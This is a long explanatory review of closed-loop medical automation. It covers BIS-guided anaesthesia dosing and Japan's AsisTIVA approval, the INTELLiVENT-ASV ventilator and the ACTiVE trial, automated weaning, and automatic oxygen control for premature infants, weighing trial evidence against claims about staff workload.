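An anaesthetic given entirely through a vein often combines three drugs. Propofol keeps the patient unconscious, remifentanil (a short-acting opioid) suppresses the response to pain, and a muscle relaxant such as rocuronium keeps the muscles slack for the surgeon. Most of the automatic systems that researchers have tested adjust the dose using the bispectral index (BIS), a score that a monitor computes from the brain's electrical activity, measured through a sensor on the forehead. The score ranges from 0 for a flat trace to 100 for a fully awake person. During surgery, anaesthetists usually aim for a score between 35 and 60, though they differ on the exact range.

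A simple way to dose from the score is the proportional-integral-derivative controller described earlier, without its derivative term. Suppose the target is 50 and the pump is giving 6 mg of propofol per kilogram per hour. The controller subtracts the target from the reading, so a positive error means that the patient is too lightly anaesthetised. The proportional part adds 0.1 mg/kg/h for each point of error. The integral part adds 0.02 mg/kg/h for each point-minute of error that has built up, where 10 points of error lasting one minute make 10 point-minutes. These constants are invented for the example. If the surgeon starts a more painful step and the reading jumps to 60, the next few minutes might go like this:

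| Minute | Reading | Error | Proportional part | Built-up error | Integral part | New rate, mg/kg/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | +10 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.20 | 7.20 |
| 2 | 57 | +7 | 0.7 | 17 | 0.34 | 7.04 |
| 3 | 55 | +5 | 0.5 | 22 | 0.44 | 6.94 |
| 4 | 53 | +3 | 0.3 | 25 | 0.50 | 6.80 |

The proportional part responds immediately but shrinks as the reading returns to 50. If the patient now needs 7 mg/kg/h to stay there, with this part alone the rate would fall back towards 6 and the reading would settle above the target. The integral part keeps growing while the reading is above 50. Once 50 point-minutes have accumulated, it supplies the missing 1 mg/kg/h even when the reading is back at 50.

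The Japanese system, AsisTIVA, uses a model of the patient instead. From the start of the infusion, it pairs each BIS reading with an estimate of the propofol concentration at that moment and fits an S-shaped curve to the pairs. It then uses the curve to find the concentration at which this patient's BIS should be 45 and sets the pump to reach it. If a patient needs more propofol than average, the curve shifts and the pump's target concentration rises.

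Remifentanil is harder to automate because, as Nagata and colleagues point out, no pain monitor is in wide use for unconscious patients. Remifentanil reduces the amount of propofol a patient needs, so their system estimates the point beyond which more remifentanil would barely reduce that amount further, and treats that as the right dose. The system measures the effect of rocuronium directly. A stimulator sends four small pulses to a nerve in the arm, and the system adjusts the dose to produce exactly one muscle twitch.

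### Delay, surgery and electrical noise

In the table, the reading starts to fall within a minute. If the drug takes longer to act and the reading stays at 60 for three extra minutes, the controller accumulates another 30 point-minutes of error and adds drug that the patient does not need. The accumulated error shrinks only while the reading is below target, so cancelling the extra 30 point-minutes might take six minutes at 45. AsisTIVA reduces this problem by predicting how much drug has already reached the blood and the brain.

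An anaesthetist who hears the surgeon announce a painful step can deepen the anaesthetic beforehand, whereas a system that reacts to BIS has to wait for the patient to respond. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot predict changes in surgical stress. To compensate, it sets remifentanil to a high rate at the start of the incision, gives an extra 50 to 100 µg when the estimated need suddenly rises, and increases both propofol and remifentanil if BIS reaches 70. As a result, it gives more remifentanil than an anaesthetist would. A February 2026 patient notice from the developers' own hospital, University of Fukui Hospital's *医学研究に関する情報公開および研究協力へのお願い* (2026), announces a study aimed at improving the product's painkiller-dosing algorithm.

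Electric scalpels and the patient's own muscle activity can corrupt the BIS signal. A controller that acted on a false reading of 70 would give more propofol to a deeply anaesthetised patient, but one that ignored the reading might miss a patient who was waking up. The monitor reports the quality of its signal, and when that quality is poor, AsisTIVA gradually raises the propofol concentration. Its minimum target is 1.4 µg/ml, or 1.0 for patients aged 80 and over. Both rules reduce the risk that a patient wakes during surgery, but they make overly deep anaesthesia more likely. One trial patient's BIS was below 35 for much of the operation because the minimum prevented the system from reducing the propofol further.

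Some faults require the anaesthetist to take over from the software. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2022) contains the review of AsisTIVA by Japan's device regulator, the Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices Agency (PMDA). If the software loses contact with a monitor or pump, it displays a warning. If it cannot recover, the anaesthetist stops it and runs the pumps by hand. If a monitor or pump itself breaks, that device raises the alarm. PMDA wanted anaesthetists to be able to recognise that automatic control was failing and to know what doses the patient had been receiving before they switched to manual control.

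The anaesthetist can also let the software control only some of the drugs. The software can dose propofol and remifentanil while the anaesthetist controls the muscle relaxant manually, or it can control the relaxant alone while the anaesthetist uses a gas for sedation. It cannot dose remifentanil without also dosing propofol, because the remifentanil calculation depends on the propofol calculation.

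### Measuring control error

Researchers often express each error as a percentage of the target:

performance error = 100 × (reading − target) / target

For a target of 50 and readings of 44, 48, 52, 57 and 61, the errors are −12%, −4%, +4%, +14% and +22%. The median performance error is +4%, so this patient was on the whole slightly too lightly anaesthetised. The median absolute performance error ignores the signs, so it is the median of 4, 4, 12, 14 and 22, which is 12%. Wobble is the median distance of the errors from their own median. Those distances are 0, 8, 10, 16 and 18 percentage points, so wobble is 10%.

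Each of these can mislead by itself. A patient who spent half the operation at 30 and half at 70 would have a median error of zero and a median absolute error of 40%. Time in range is easier to grasp, but it depends on the range chosen. Four of the five readings above are within 10 points of the target, but only three fall between 35 and 55. It also treats readings just outside the range the same as those far outside, although even a brief period at 80 could mean the patient is awake.

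### What the trials found

Felippe and colleagues published a meta-analysis in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia* in April 2026. According to Eichhorn (2026), in *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*, it combined 17 trials with 1,898 patients and compared closed-loop systems with clinicians adjusting the drugs by hand. The systems increased the time patients spent within 10 BIS points of the target by 17.6%. If that means percentage points, the increase is about 26 minutes in a two-and-a-half-hour operation. Patients also spent less time below 40, where anaesthesia is too deep, and no more time above 60, where it is too light.

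Wingert and colleagues report that an earlier meta-analysis by Brogi and colleagues (2017) found a 17.4% gain in time at the desired depth. The two reviews probably share many trials, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. It does suggest that anaesthetists would learn very little from another small trial of time in range.

Automation may also make care more uniform. *Recent advances in the technology of anesthesia* (Seger and Cannesson, 2020) describes a multicentre trial of a system that controlled propofol and fentanyl using BIS and heart rate. The quality of control differed significantly between hospitals with manual dosing, but this difference nearly disappeared with automatic dosing.

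The Japanese researchers ran two randomised trials of three-drug control. In the first, with 28 patients in each group, the system kept sedation, pain control and muscle relaxation all acceptable for 73.2% of the operation, compared with 59.9% for anaesthetists. The researchers then added safety features and tested the new version in 2020 at five hospitals, with 60 patients in each group. This trial was the basis for the Japanese approval.

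| Share of operating time at an acceptable level, second trial | Automatic | Manual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sedation | 96.4% | 89.9% |
| Pain control | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Muscle relaxation | 90.8% | 72.3% |
| Sedation and pain control together | 96.1% | 89.9% |
| All three together | 87.2% | 65.2% |

The main result, in the bottom row, favours the machine by 22 percentage points, but the gap shrinks to about 6 points when muscle relaxation is excluded. The trial counted muscle relaxation as acceptable only when the nerve stimulator produced exactly one twitch, so two twitches were a failure even if the surgeon noticed nothing. Nagata and colleagues consider muscle relaxation less important than sedation and pain control, and suggest automating it only in operations that require it.

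The comparison was otherwise fairly demanding. The anaesthetists in the manual group were experienced with intravenous anaesthesia, had the same targets and used a pump that calculated propofol concentrations. They also knew that researchers were measuring their control, which might have made them more careful than usual.

A French trial gave more mixed results. Hureau, Caillau and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, tested a system that doses only remifentanil, in 52 patients having burn surgery in Lille. The system estimates the response to pain from small variations in heart rate, on an index from 0 to 100, and is designed to keep the average between 50 and 75. Safety rules based on blood pressure and heart rate take priority. If systolic pressure falls below 80 mmHg, the system stops the remifentanil. If it is between 80 and 100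 and falling, the system cuts the rate in proportion to the margin left above 80, so a drop from 95 to 90 reduces the rate by a third.

The system met its main goal of reducing remifentanil use, with a median dose 18% lower than under manual control. But it was no better than manual control at keeping the average index between 50 and 70, where patients in both groups spent 46% of the time. In 9 of the 26 automatic cases, the anaesthetist had to interrupt the system to give an extra dose. Pain and morphine use after surgery were similar in both groups. Hureau and colleagues thought the reduction in remifentanil might be too small to matter clinically.

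They put more weight on stable blood pressure and heart rate. Patients in the automatic group spent a median of 4.2% of the procedure with a reading that was too high or too low, against 19.4% in the manual group. However, these medians cover only the patients who had such an episode, 12 in the automatic group and 8 in the manual group, and that difference in numbers could easily be chance. The episodes were shorter under automatic control, but there is no sign that fewer patients had one.

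### Whether patients do better

These trials mainly measured process, but some also recorded patient outcomes, with modest results. In the 2026 meta-analysis, patients had their breathing tubes removed sooner after closed-loop anaesthesia. In the second Japanese trial, patients took 9.4 minutes to wake with automatic control and 8.4 minutes with manual control, a difference that chance could explain. *Summary of "Safety and efficacy of an automated anesthesia delivery system"* (Huang, 2023) reports that the first Japanese trial found no significant difference in nausea, shivering, delirium or painkiller use.

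Nagata and colleagues reported that adverse events were significantly less common with their system, affecting 90% of patients compared with 100% under manual control. The most common event by far was ordinary pain from the operation, which affected 80% of patients under automatic control and 92% under manual control, so the result is weak evidence about safety. No patient in the automatic group had a serious adverse event that investigators thought the system might have caused, but with only 60 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

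The case for tighter control would be stronger if very deep anaesthesia harmed patients. Wingert and colleagues cite many studies linking it to higher mortality, but sicker patients may reach low BIS values on ordinary doses. Sneyd (2022), in *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, cites a randomised trial in high-risk patients in which aiming for a BIS of 50 rather than 35 reduced new delirium from 28% to 19%. In another trial of patients having spinal surgery, lighter sedation made no overall difference to delirium. Sneyd considers it unproven that BIS monitoring protects patients' thinking and memory after surgery.

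Even if the delirium result holds up, it is evidence about which target to choose, not about whether to automate delivery. Clinicians in that trial achieved median readings of 51 and 38, close enough to the two targets to produce a difference. A closed-loop system could help by keeping patients from drifting too deep, but it would also reliably hold them at 35 if that were the target.

In a 2020 randomised trial, Joosten and colleagues tested the link to patient outcomes more directly. They used several closed-loop systems together and measured delayed neurocognitive recovery, a decline in thinking and memory after surgery. Seger and Cannesson cite the trial as a sign that automatic anaesthesia "might" improve recovery, and they call for more research on whether tighter control matters clinically. Any benefit could have come from one of the other systems rather than from the control of anaesthetic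 depth.

### What is on sale

In June 2021, before it had such a product to approve, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published nonbinding criteria for evaluating closed-loop medical devices, to speed up development and review (*次世代医療機器評価指標の公表について*, 2021). The manufacturer Nihon Kohden applied for approval that September. The ministry's notice to local governments, *新医療機器として承認された医療機器について* (2022), gives the approval date as 29 September 2022, one day short of a year after the application. Approval of Sedasys in the United States had taken more than five years.

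One likely reason for the difference is that Nihon Kohden did not ask to change who gives the anaesthetic, whereas Sedasys needed an exception to the restriction on who could give propofol. The approval requires the software's users to be anaesthetists with suitable knowledge and training, and they must monitor the patient throughout. The software also keeps each drug within the dose range on its existing Japanese label.

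The approval excludes the sickest patients, pregnant women, and people having heart surgery, major blood vessel surgery or deliberate cooling. PMDA thought that these patients needed unusual dosing and that the trial could not show whether the system would work for them. PMDA also required a follow-up survey of 150 patients, half of them with severe systemic disease, because only two such patients had received automatic control in the trial.

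The Japanese Society of Anesthesiologists published guidelines for hospitals and users in spring 2023, before AsisTIVA's launch. Evidence of its use since then is thin. In a later Japanese trial, reported in *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension* (2025), AsisTIVA gave the anaesthetic while the researchers tested a different system for fluids. The trial shows the product working in an operating theatre, but not how many hospitals have bought it or how often they use it.

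No other country had approved AsisTIVA at the time of PMDA's review. Seger and Cannesson wrote in 2020 that the United States had no approved, truly automated anaesthesia system, although machines that adjust anaesthetic gas automatically were already on sale in some other markets. They expected automation to become normal in operating theatres within ten years.

Target-controlled infusion, a related open-loop method, has spread much further. The anaesthetist chooses a drug concentration, such as 3 µg/ml of propofol in the blood, and the pump calculates the infusion rate needed to reach it from the patient's details and a model based on other people. The pump does not measure the drug's effect on the patient, so if the patient is still too lightly anaesthetised at that concentration, the anaesthetist has to notice and choose a higher one. Sneyd describes target-controlled infusion as the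 preferred way to give propofol everywhere except the United States, where it lacked approval in 2022.

Wingert and colleagues attribute American resistance to open-loop and closed-loop devices to regulatory issues, safety, liability and the lack of convincing evidence that patients do better. They do not say which mattered most. Money may also be a factor. Sneyd notes that companies have little commercial incentive to develop licences and equipment for generic drugs, and propofol is generic. A company that paid for American trials of target-controlled propofol would be testing a drug that its competitors also sell. The pumps are widely used elsewhere, which makes it hard to believe that they are too dangerous but does not show that they improve outcomes.

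### Anaesthetists' reasons for and against

Much of the discussion of what anaesthetists think comes from researchers who build or favour these systems. Their accounts help identify possible reasons but cannot show how common each one is.

Seger and Cannesson argue that automation can threaten anaesthetists' sense of purpose and professional identity. They compare resistance to automation with the dairy industry's campaign against margarine, which led to laws requiring it to be dyed pink. Nagata and colleagues mention a more practical fear, losing one's job. They say they designed their trials to test whether the machine was no worse than an anaesthetist, rather than better, partly to avoid causing this anxiety. PMDA objected to Nihon Kohden's proposed name for the product, "Robotic Anesthesia Software", because it might suggest a replacement for anaesthetists. The approved name is "Syringe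 Pump Control Software for Assisting Total Intravenous Anesthesia".

The margarine comparison is a bit unfair, because an anaesthetist can reject a closed-loop system for reasons unrelated to status. Nagata and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot accommodate an anaesthetist who prefers to rely more on pain relief and less on sedation, or the reverse. Its sensors are unreliable in some patients and during parts of some operations. Trials also have not clearly shown whether patients recover better with closed-loop systems.

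Hureau and colleagues argue that an anaesthetist should be able to see why the machine is raising or lowering the dose, in order to know when to stop it. Their own system's rules are simple enough to follow at the bedside. AsisTIVA's fitted curves are harder to check, though its screen shows the predicted drug concentrations and recent doses. Bainbridge's suggestion that a computer may need to use cruder methods so that its operator can follow them applies here. Nobody has shown how much accuracy anaesthetists would have to give up.

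The arguments for automating anaesthesia are mostly about consistency and attention. People get tired and distracted, while a machine can make small corrections all day. Nagata and colleagues also hope that automation will reduce differences in quality between hospitals.

### What a supervisor who stays can save

Nihon Kohden presented its software as a response to Japan's shortage of anaesthetists. Its application cited about 11,700 anaesthetists for 2.38 million operations under general anaesthesia a year. *事後評価報告書* (2025), published by the national medical research agency AMED, gives newer figures of about 13,000 anaesthetists and 2.85 million operations. Operations per anaesthetist thus rose from roughly 203 to 219. Both documents describe long working hours and particular difficulty in finding anaesthetists outside the cities.

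PMDA did not accept that the software would shorten those hours. An anaesthetist has to supervise it, so an operation takes up just as much of the anaesthetist's time. The French trial suggests there is little manual work to remove. Anaesthetists using manual control changed the remifentanil setting a median of 7 times and the propofol target 4 times, during anaesthetics that typically lasted about 80 minutes. At 20 seconds per change, that is less than four minutes of work. The automatic system changed the remifentanil setting 57 times, which no anaesthetist would want to do by hand, but the extra changes do not save the anaesthetist any work.

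The usual reply is that adjusting pumps takes attention as well as time. An anaesthetist who no longer has to keep comparing BIS with the propofol rate could spend more time watching for blood loss, talking to the surgeon or planning the patient's pain relief. This is plausible, particularly because the surgeon can warn the anaesthetist of painful steps, and the system gets no such warning. PMDA accepted that the software could help with monitoring and pump adjustments. Nihon Kohden also claimed that it could reduce mistakes caused by fatigue in long operations, which PMDA thought was reasonable but noted that the trial had not shown. The trial's endpoints did not include workload or attention.

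Supervision also creates work, because somebody has to connect the pumps, check the quality of the brain signal and decide whether a strange reading is noise. In the second Japanese trial, researchers dropped one patient in the automatic group from the main analysis because the remifentanil and rocuronium pumps had been set up in reverse order. Staff can mix up syringes without a computer too, but an algorithm designed on the assumption that each pump holds the right drug cannot correct for the mistake. An anaesthetist with more time to look elsewhere may also become complacent and check back less often.

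The financial case for a hospital is weak unless the system improves recovery or shortens the time in theatre, because the hospital pays for the software and still pays the anaesthetist. Large savings in labour would require one anaesthetist to cover several rooms, or somebody with less training to stay with the patient. According to AMED's report, Japan is considering anaesthesia by people other than anaesthetists, and there are many concerns about its safety. The trials of AsisTIVA cannot settle those concerns, because an anaesthetist continuously monitored every patient on the automatic system. The approval does not allow other staff to replace the anaesthetist either, so a rural hospital that cannot find an anaesthetist cannot use the software without one.

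## Ventilators that adjust themselves

An anaesthetist stays with a patient for the few hours of an operation, but nobody stays beside an intensive care ventilator for the days or weeks a patient may need it. Intensive care staff adjust the settings once an hour at best, according to Botta, Tsonas and colleagues (2022). A closed-loop system can adjust them at every breath, so it can take over more work in intensive care than in an operating theatre. Their paper, *Effect of Automated Closed-loop ventilation versus convenTional VEntilation on duration and quality*, is the protocol for ACTiVE, a trial of whether such a system gets patients off the ventilator sooner. The results, published in December 2025, showed that it did not.

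### What INTELLiVENT-ASV controls

The system in ACTiVE was INTELLiVENT-ASV, a mode on ventilators made by the Swiss company Hamilton Medical. It uses three sensors, according to Hamilton Medical's *INTELLiVENT-ASV*. The first measures oxygen saturation, the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. The second measures carbon dioxide in the air the patient breathes out. The third measures airflow close to the patient's mouth, which shows how stiff the lungs are and whether the patient is trying to breathe.

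A clinician enters the patient's sex and height, which predict lung size, and selects a condition if one applies: brain injury, chronically high carbon dioxide, or acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe inflammation of the lungs. The clinician also sets the target ranges. For a patient with none of these conditions, ACTiVE used 92–96% for oxygen saturation and 35–45 mmHg for exhaled carbon dioxide. The software then controls the size of each breath, the number of breaths per minute, the percentage of oxygen in the gas, and positive end-expiratory pressure (PEEP), the pressure that remains in the lungs between breaths and keeps the air sacs from collapsing.

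If exhaled carbon dioxide rises above its range, the software moves more air per minute by giving bigger breaths or more of them. It could deliver six litres a minute as 12 breaths of 500 ml or 20 breaths of 300 ml. Perhaps 130 ml of each breath only fills the windpipe and other airways, where no gas exchange occurs, so the air sacs receive about 4.4 litres a minute with the slower pattern and 3.4 litres with the faster one. But bigger breaths need more force to stretch the lungs. The software uses the measured stiffness and resistance to calculate the combination that takes the least work, an idea that von Platen and colleagues trace to a 1950 paper by Otis and others. A patient with stiff lungs therefore gets smaller, faster breaths.

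If oxygen saturation falls, the software raises the oxygen percentage, the PEEP or both, within limits. In *POStoperative INTELLiVENT-adaptive support VEntilation in cardiac surgery patients (POSITiVE) II*, a trial protocol for patients recovering from heart surgery, those limits are 30–100% oxygen and a PEEP of 5–12 cm of water. The clinician can keep control of PEEP and leave the rest to the software.

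Exhaled carbon dioxide is only an indirect measure of carbon dioxide in the blood, and the two diverge in diseased lungs. If the sensor shows 40 mmHg while arterial blood is at 50, the system will steadily hold the wrong value. It cannot detect this error by itself, so the supervisor still has to take blood samples. Under the heart surgery protocol, staff shift the target whenever a blood test shows a gap of 5 mmHg or more.

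The mode can also manage weaning, the gradual withdrawal of the ventilator's help. With this function on, the software reduces its support as the patient breathes more. It can then run a spontaneous breathing trial, about 30 minutes on minimal support, and restores the earlier settings if the patient struggles. Staff still decide when to remove the breathing tube.

SmartCare, from the German company Dräger, automates only weaning. Staff can use it once a patient is breathing for themselves, and it controls one main setting, the pressure with which the ventilator assists each breath. Staff choose the oxygen percentage and PEEP. SmartCare lowers the pressure step by step while the patient's breathing stays comfortable, tests the patient on minimal support, and displays a message when the patient seems ready to come off the ventilator. In the terms used earlier, SmartCare acts without consent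 when it changes the pressure and is an advisory system for removing the tube.

### The ACTiVE trial

*Effect of Automated Closed-Loop Ventilation vs Protocolized Conventional Ventilation on Ventilator-Free Days* (2026) reports the results of the ACTiVE trial. Between October 2020 and June 2025, seven intensive care units in the Netherlands and Switzerland randomised 1,514 adults who had been on a ventilator for less than an hour and would probably need it for at least a day. A Dutch public agency paid for the trial, and Botta and colleagues state that Hamilton Medical had no part in its design or reporting.

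The researchers analysed only 1,201 of those patients because of missing consent. They wanted to start the assigned mode within an hour, when the patient was unconscious and relatives might not have arrived, so Dutch and Swiss staff began treatment first and asked for consent afterwards (deferred consent). If nobody gave written consent within 72 hours, the researchers had to exclude the patient and stop using the data. This removed 150 patients from the automatic group and 163 from the conventional group.

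Losing a fifth of the patients after randomisation could unbalance the groups, but the loss was nearly equal in both and did not depend on a clinician's opinion of how the patient was doing. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE*, an appraisal on a website that reviews intensive care trials, therefore lists the exclusions as a weakness, but not one that invalidates the trial. The patients who remained may still differ from those who left, for example because relatives of someone who dies on the first day are presumably harder to ask for consent.

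The main outcome was ventilator-free days, the number of days in the first 28 on which a patient was alive and off the ventilator. A survivor who comes off for good after five days scores about 23. A patient who dies within the 28 days scores zero, even after a week of breathing unaided, because otherwise a treatment could look better when deaths shortened the time patients spent on the ventilator.

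| | Automatic | Conventional |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients analysed | 602 | 599 |
| Median ventilator-free days | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Days on the ventilator, survivors | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Died within 28 days | 37.2% | 36.5% |
| Severe low blood oxygen | 16.0% | 21.1% |
| Needed a rescue treatment | 14.4% | 20.3% |

The odds ratio for ventilator-free days was 0.91 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.06, p = 0.23), which is compatible with no difference. The trial was probably less sensitive than its designers intended, because they assumed a standard deviation of 9 days. With more than a third of patients at zero ventilator-free days and a quarter above 26, the actual standard deviation must have been larger. The results for survivors are more informative. Survivors in the automatic group spent 0.7 days longer on the ventilator, with a confidence interval from no difference to 1.4 days longer. This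 makes the 1.5-day reduction the researchers hoped for very unlikely.

The system did better on the quality of ventilation. The researchers classed breaths as optimal, acceptable or critical by size, airway pressure, exhaled carbon dioxide and oxygen saturation. The odds of a breath being in a better class were 1.5 times as high with automatic control, and 26.9% of breaths were critical, compared with 45.0% without it. Only 13% of the patients had enough recorded data for this comparison, and The Bottom Line warns that they may not represent the rest.

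Severe low oxygen, severe high carbon dioxide and rescue treatments were also less common in the automatic group. Most of the difference in rescue treatments came from turning patients face down, which helps badly damaged lungs take up oxygen. None of these differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested. This correction requires stronger evidence for each outcome because testing twenty at the usual threshold would produce about one false positive on average, even if there were no real differences. Staff also knew which mode each patient was on, which may have influenced their choice of rescue treatments. These results are a good reason to do further research in patients with severe lung disease, but a weak reason to buy the software.

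The protocol for the conventional group called for breaths of 6–8 ml per kilogram of predicted body weight, a ceiling on airway pressure and the lowest oxygen percentage that would keep saturation in range. Staff checked three times a day whether each patient could manage with less help from the ventilator. Both groups had the same rules for sedation and for removing the tube. ACTiVE therefore compared the software with attentive clinicians who were interested in ventilation and had a protocol. It is weaker evidence about a hospital where a tired junior doctor sets the ventilator in the evening and doesn't look at it again until morning.

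### The earlier trials of weaning

Before ACTiVE, the evidence on patient outcomes looked better for automation in general than for INTELLiVENT-ASV. NEJM Clinician summarised a meta-analysis of 62 randomised trials of automated weaning with about 5,000 patients. In adults, automation shortened ventilation by an average of 1.7 days and intensive care stays by 1.6 days, and fewer patients needed their breathing tube put back in.

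These trials averaged about 80 patients each. A small trial can produce a large effect by chance, and journals are more likely to publish it when it does. NEJM Clinician noted in its comment on ACTiVE that most of the earlier studies were small or came from units whose practice varied. If some doctors in a unit start weaning on the second day and others on the fourth, software that always starts promptly will save time. ACTiVE's protocol had already removed much of that delay. Survivors in its conventional group were on the ventilator for only 2.6 days, so saving 1.7 days would have cut their time by about two-thirds.

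Goossen, Schultz and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of closed loop ventilation on ventilator settings, patient outcomes*, reviewed 51 randomised trials of six commercial systems. They rated SmartCare better than conventional care in six of the nine trials that reported patient outcomes for it, no different in two and worse in one. The largest of the nine, with 300 surgical patients, found no difference. In the trial where SmartCare did worse, respiratory physiotherapists weaned the comparison patients by hand. These results fit the idea that automated weaning helps most where nobody is paying close attention to weaning.

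INTELLiVENT-ASV did not improve patient outcomes in any of the eight trials in the review, although it improved the ventilator settings in four. The largest of these trials had 265 patients. Goossen and colleagues reasonably argued that such trials were too small to settle whether it improved outcomes, and ACTiVE had more patients than all eight together. Hamilton Medical had started its own trial in adults, with a planned maximum of 576 patients, but the company's *EASiVENT Study Comparing INTELLiVENT-ASV vs Non Automated Ventilation in Adult ICU Patients* lists it as terminated at 62.

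### Oxygen for premature infants

Automatic oxygen control for premature infants has developed in much the same way. Maiwald, Niemarkt and colleagues (2019) explain in *Effects of closed-loop automatic control of the inspiratory fraction of oxygen (FiO2-C)* that most babies born before 28 weeks need extra oxygen, and that their oxygen levels often swing between too low and too high. Too little oxygen can injure the brain and gut, and too much can damage the growing blood vessels of the retina and cause blindness. A nurse correcting each swing by hand would have to adjust the oxygen all day.

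The controller reads saturation from a sensor on the baby's skin and changes the oxygen percentage. If a baby on 30% oxygen stops breathing for some seconds and saturation falls to 80%, the controller might raise the oxygen to 45%. When the baby breathes again, saturation climbs quickly, and 45% is then too much. The registry entry *Automatic Oxygen Control (SPOC) in Preterm Infants* (2018) describes how one German system handles this. The system calculates a baseline, which is the average oxygen percentage over the previous five minutes. A revised version returns to that baseline faster after an episode and waits before going below it, because cutting the oxygen too soon could make saturation fall again. The user sets a maximum.

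Small trials consistently favoured such controllers. Goossen and colleagues include three trials of the Avea-CLiO2 system, with 27, 32 and 80 infants, each of whom spent some time on automatic and some on manual control. In all three, infants on automatic control spent more time in the target range, had fewer episodes of low oxygen and needed fewer manual adjustments. But the periods were too short to show an effect on survival or eyesight. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Effects of closed loop automatic control of FiO2 in extremely preterm infants* describes a larger trial, FiO2-C, whose investigators wanted to test the technology before hospitals adopted it without a proper evaluation.

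In *Automatic versus manual control of oxygen and neonatal clinical outcomes*, Franz, Maiwald and colleagues (2026) randomised 1,082 infants born between 23 and 28 weeks to automatic or manual oxygen control, in 32 units across China, Germany, the Netherlands and the UK. The main outcome combined death, necrotising enterocolitis (a severe bowel disease), chronic lung disease and severe damage to the retina. It occurred in 39% of infants with automatic control and 41% with manual control. The rates of each component were also similar. In both groups 9% of infants died, and severe retinal damage occurred in 18% with automatic control and 19% with manual control.

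This result leaves a wider range of effects possible than ACTiVE's does. Recruitment was poor and the researchers stopped the trial early. The odds ratio was 0.90, with an interval from 0.65 to 1.24. Starting from 41%, that range corresponds to a rate of 31% to 46% with automatic control. The trial cannot rule out a fall to 31%, which would be a very large benefit. The registry MedPath lists a second main outcome, death or impaired development at two years of age, and the result for it could differ if brief spells of low oxygen mostly affect the brain.

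Franz and colleagues concluded that hospitals might consider long-term automatic control a safe way to reduce staff workload. They also recorded four serious software incidents, none of which appeared to harm a baby, and recommended testing the algorithms before routine use.

### How control can improve without helping patients

ACTiVE's result is partly due to how little there was left to improve. When patients entered the trial, their breaths averaged about 6.5 ml per kilogram, near the bottom of the recommended range. Airway pressure at the end of a breath was 19 cm of water, well below the protocol's limit of 30. Adjusting a ventilator may prevent injury when its settings are dangerous, but it probably prevents very little when they are already safe.

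Many of these patients also stayed on the ventilator for reasons that a closed-loop system could not change, however well it adjusted their breaths. About half needed ventilation after a cardiac arrest or because of a neurological problem, and they could come off only once they were awake and could cough. Staff also wanted a normal temperature and stable circulation before removing the tube.

The remaining effect could be very small. As a hypothetical example, suppose poor settings injure the lungs of one patient in 20, each injury adds five days on the ventilator, and automatic control prevents half of these injuries. The average saving would be 5 × 1/20 × 1/2 = 0.125 days, or three hours, per patient. ACTiVE's designers calculated that they needed 1,200 patients to detect a difference of 1.5 days, which is 12 times as large. The required number of patients grows with the square of that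 ratio, so detecting a three-hour difference would take 144 times as many, or about 170,000. The system would help one patient in 40, but no feasible trial of this design would detect the benefit. A trial restricted to patients with bad lungs would have a better chance.

Process measures can also conflict with each other. *Comparison of an entirely automated ventilation mode, Intellivent-ASV, with conventional ventilation* describes a trial in 24 patients with ARDS. Patients on automatic control spent 78% of the time at an optimal oxygen saturation, compared with 44% for those on conventional ventilation. But they also received larger breaths (7.9 ml/kg compared with 7.2), and large breaths can injure lungs. Whether this is better ventilation depends on how much weight each measure gets. ACTiVE's researchers combined several measures into one classification, which The Bottom Line calls subjective,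 and the choice of boundaries affects how much better automatic control appears.

For the infants, steadier oxygen saturation may not lead to much less disease. If automation adds ten percentage points to time in range, an infant spends 2.4 more hours a day in the target range. But a baby born at 25 weeks has immature lungs, gut and eyes however steady the oxygen is, and infection and ventilator pressure can also do damage. Infants with more low-oxygen episodes do worse. Some of them may have more episodes because they are already sicker, in which case preventing the episodes would not prevent the illness.

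Intensive care doctors do not know whether their choice among ordinary ventilator modes matters. *Effect of Ventilator Mode on Ventilator-Free Days in Critically Ill Adults*, a trial of three common modes, treated this as an open question, so it would be odd to assume the answer for an automated mode.

### The work it saves

If patients do equally well, the case for automation rests on reducing staff workload. The most common measure of workload is the number of manual changes to settings. In the trial of 24 patients with ARDS, staff made a median of 2 manual changes over 48 hours with INTELLiVENT-ASV and 17 with conventional ventilation. Hamilton Medical's *Hyperoxemia in the ICU* cites another trial in which manual changes to the oxygen percentage fell from three a day to none. In the review by Goossen and colleagues, all five INTELLiVENT-ASV trials that reported workload favoured the automatic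 mode.

Seventeen changes in 48 hours is about one every three hours. Even if each change took a full minute, the automatic mode would save less than eight minutes per patient per day. As with anaesthesia, that estimate leaves out the attention each decision takes. Goossen and colleagues concluded that nobody had studied workload in enough detail, and they recommended scores that cover most of what an intensive care nurse does.

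Alarms may offset some of the work that automation saves. *Effects of Automated Versus Conventional Ventilation on Quality of Oxygenation* (Botta, van Meenen and colleagues, 2024) compared three hours on each mode in 53 patients. Staff changed the oxygen-related settings less often with automatic control, but the ventilator's oxygen alarms went off more often and for longer. An alarm interrupts the nurse, while a routine adjustment can usually wait a few minutes. Automatic control managed oxygen no better than manual control, perhaps because the periods were short and the patients stable. The paper suggests that in well-funded hospitals the greatest benefit of automation may be a lighter workload for staff. That is plausible, but ACTiVE's published outcomes do not include workload.

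### When clinicians switch it off

The best evidence on how the mode works in ordinary use comes from a Japanese unit that made it the first choice for every patient on a suitable ventilator. Katayama, Tonai and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive factors for successful INTELLiVENT-ASV® use*, reviewed 189 patients over three years. Doctors managed 71% of them with the mode, apart from interruptions of less than a day. For the other 54, they used something else for a day or more, or never started the mode.

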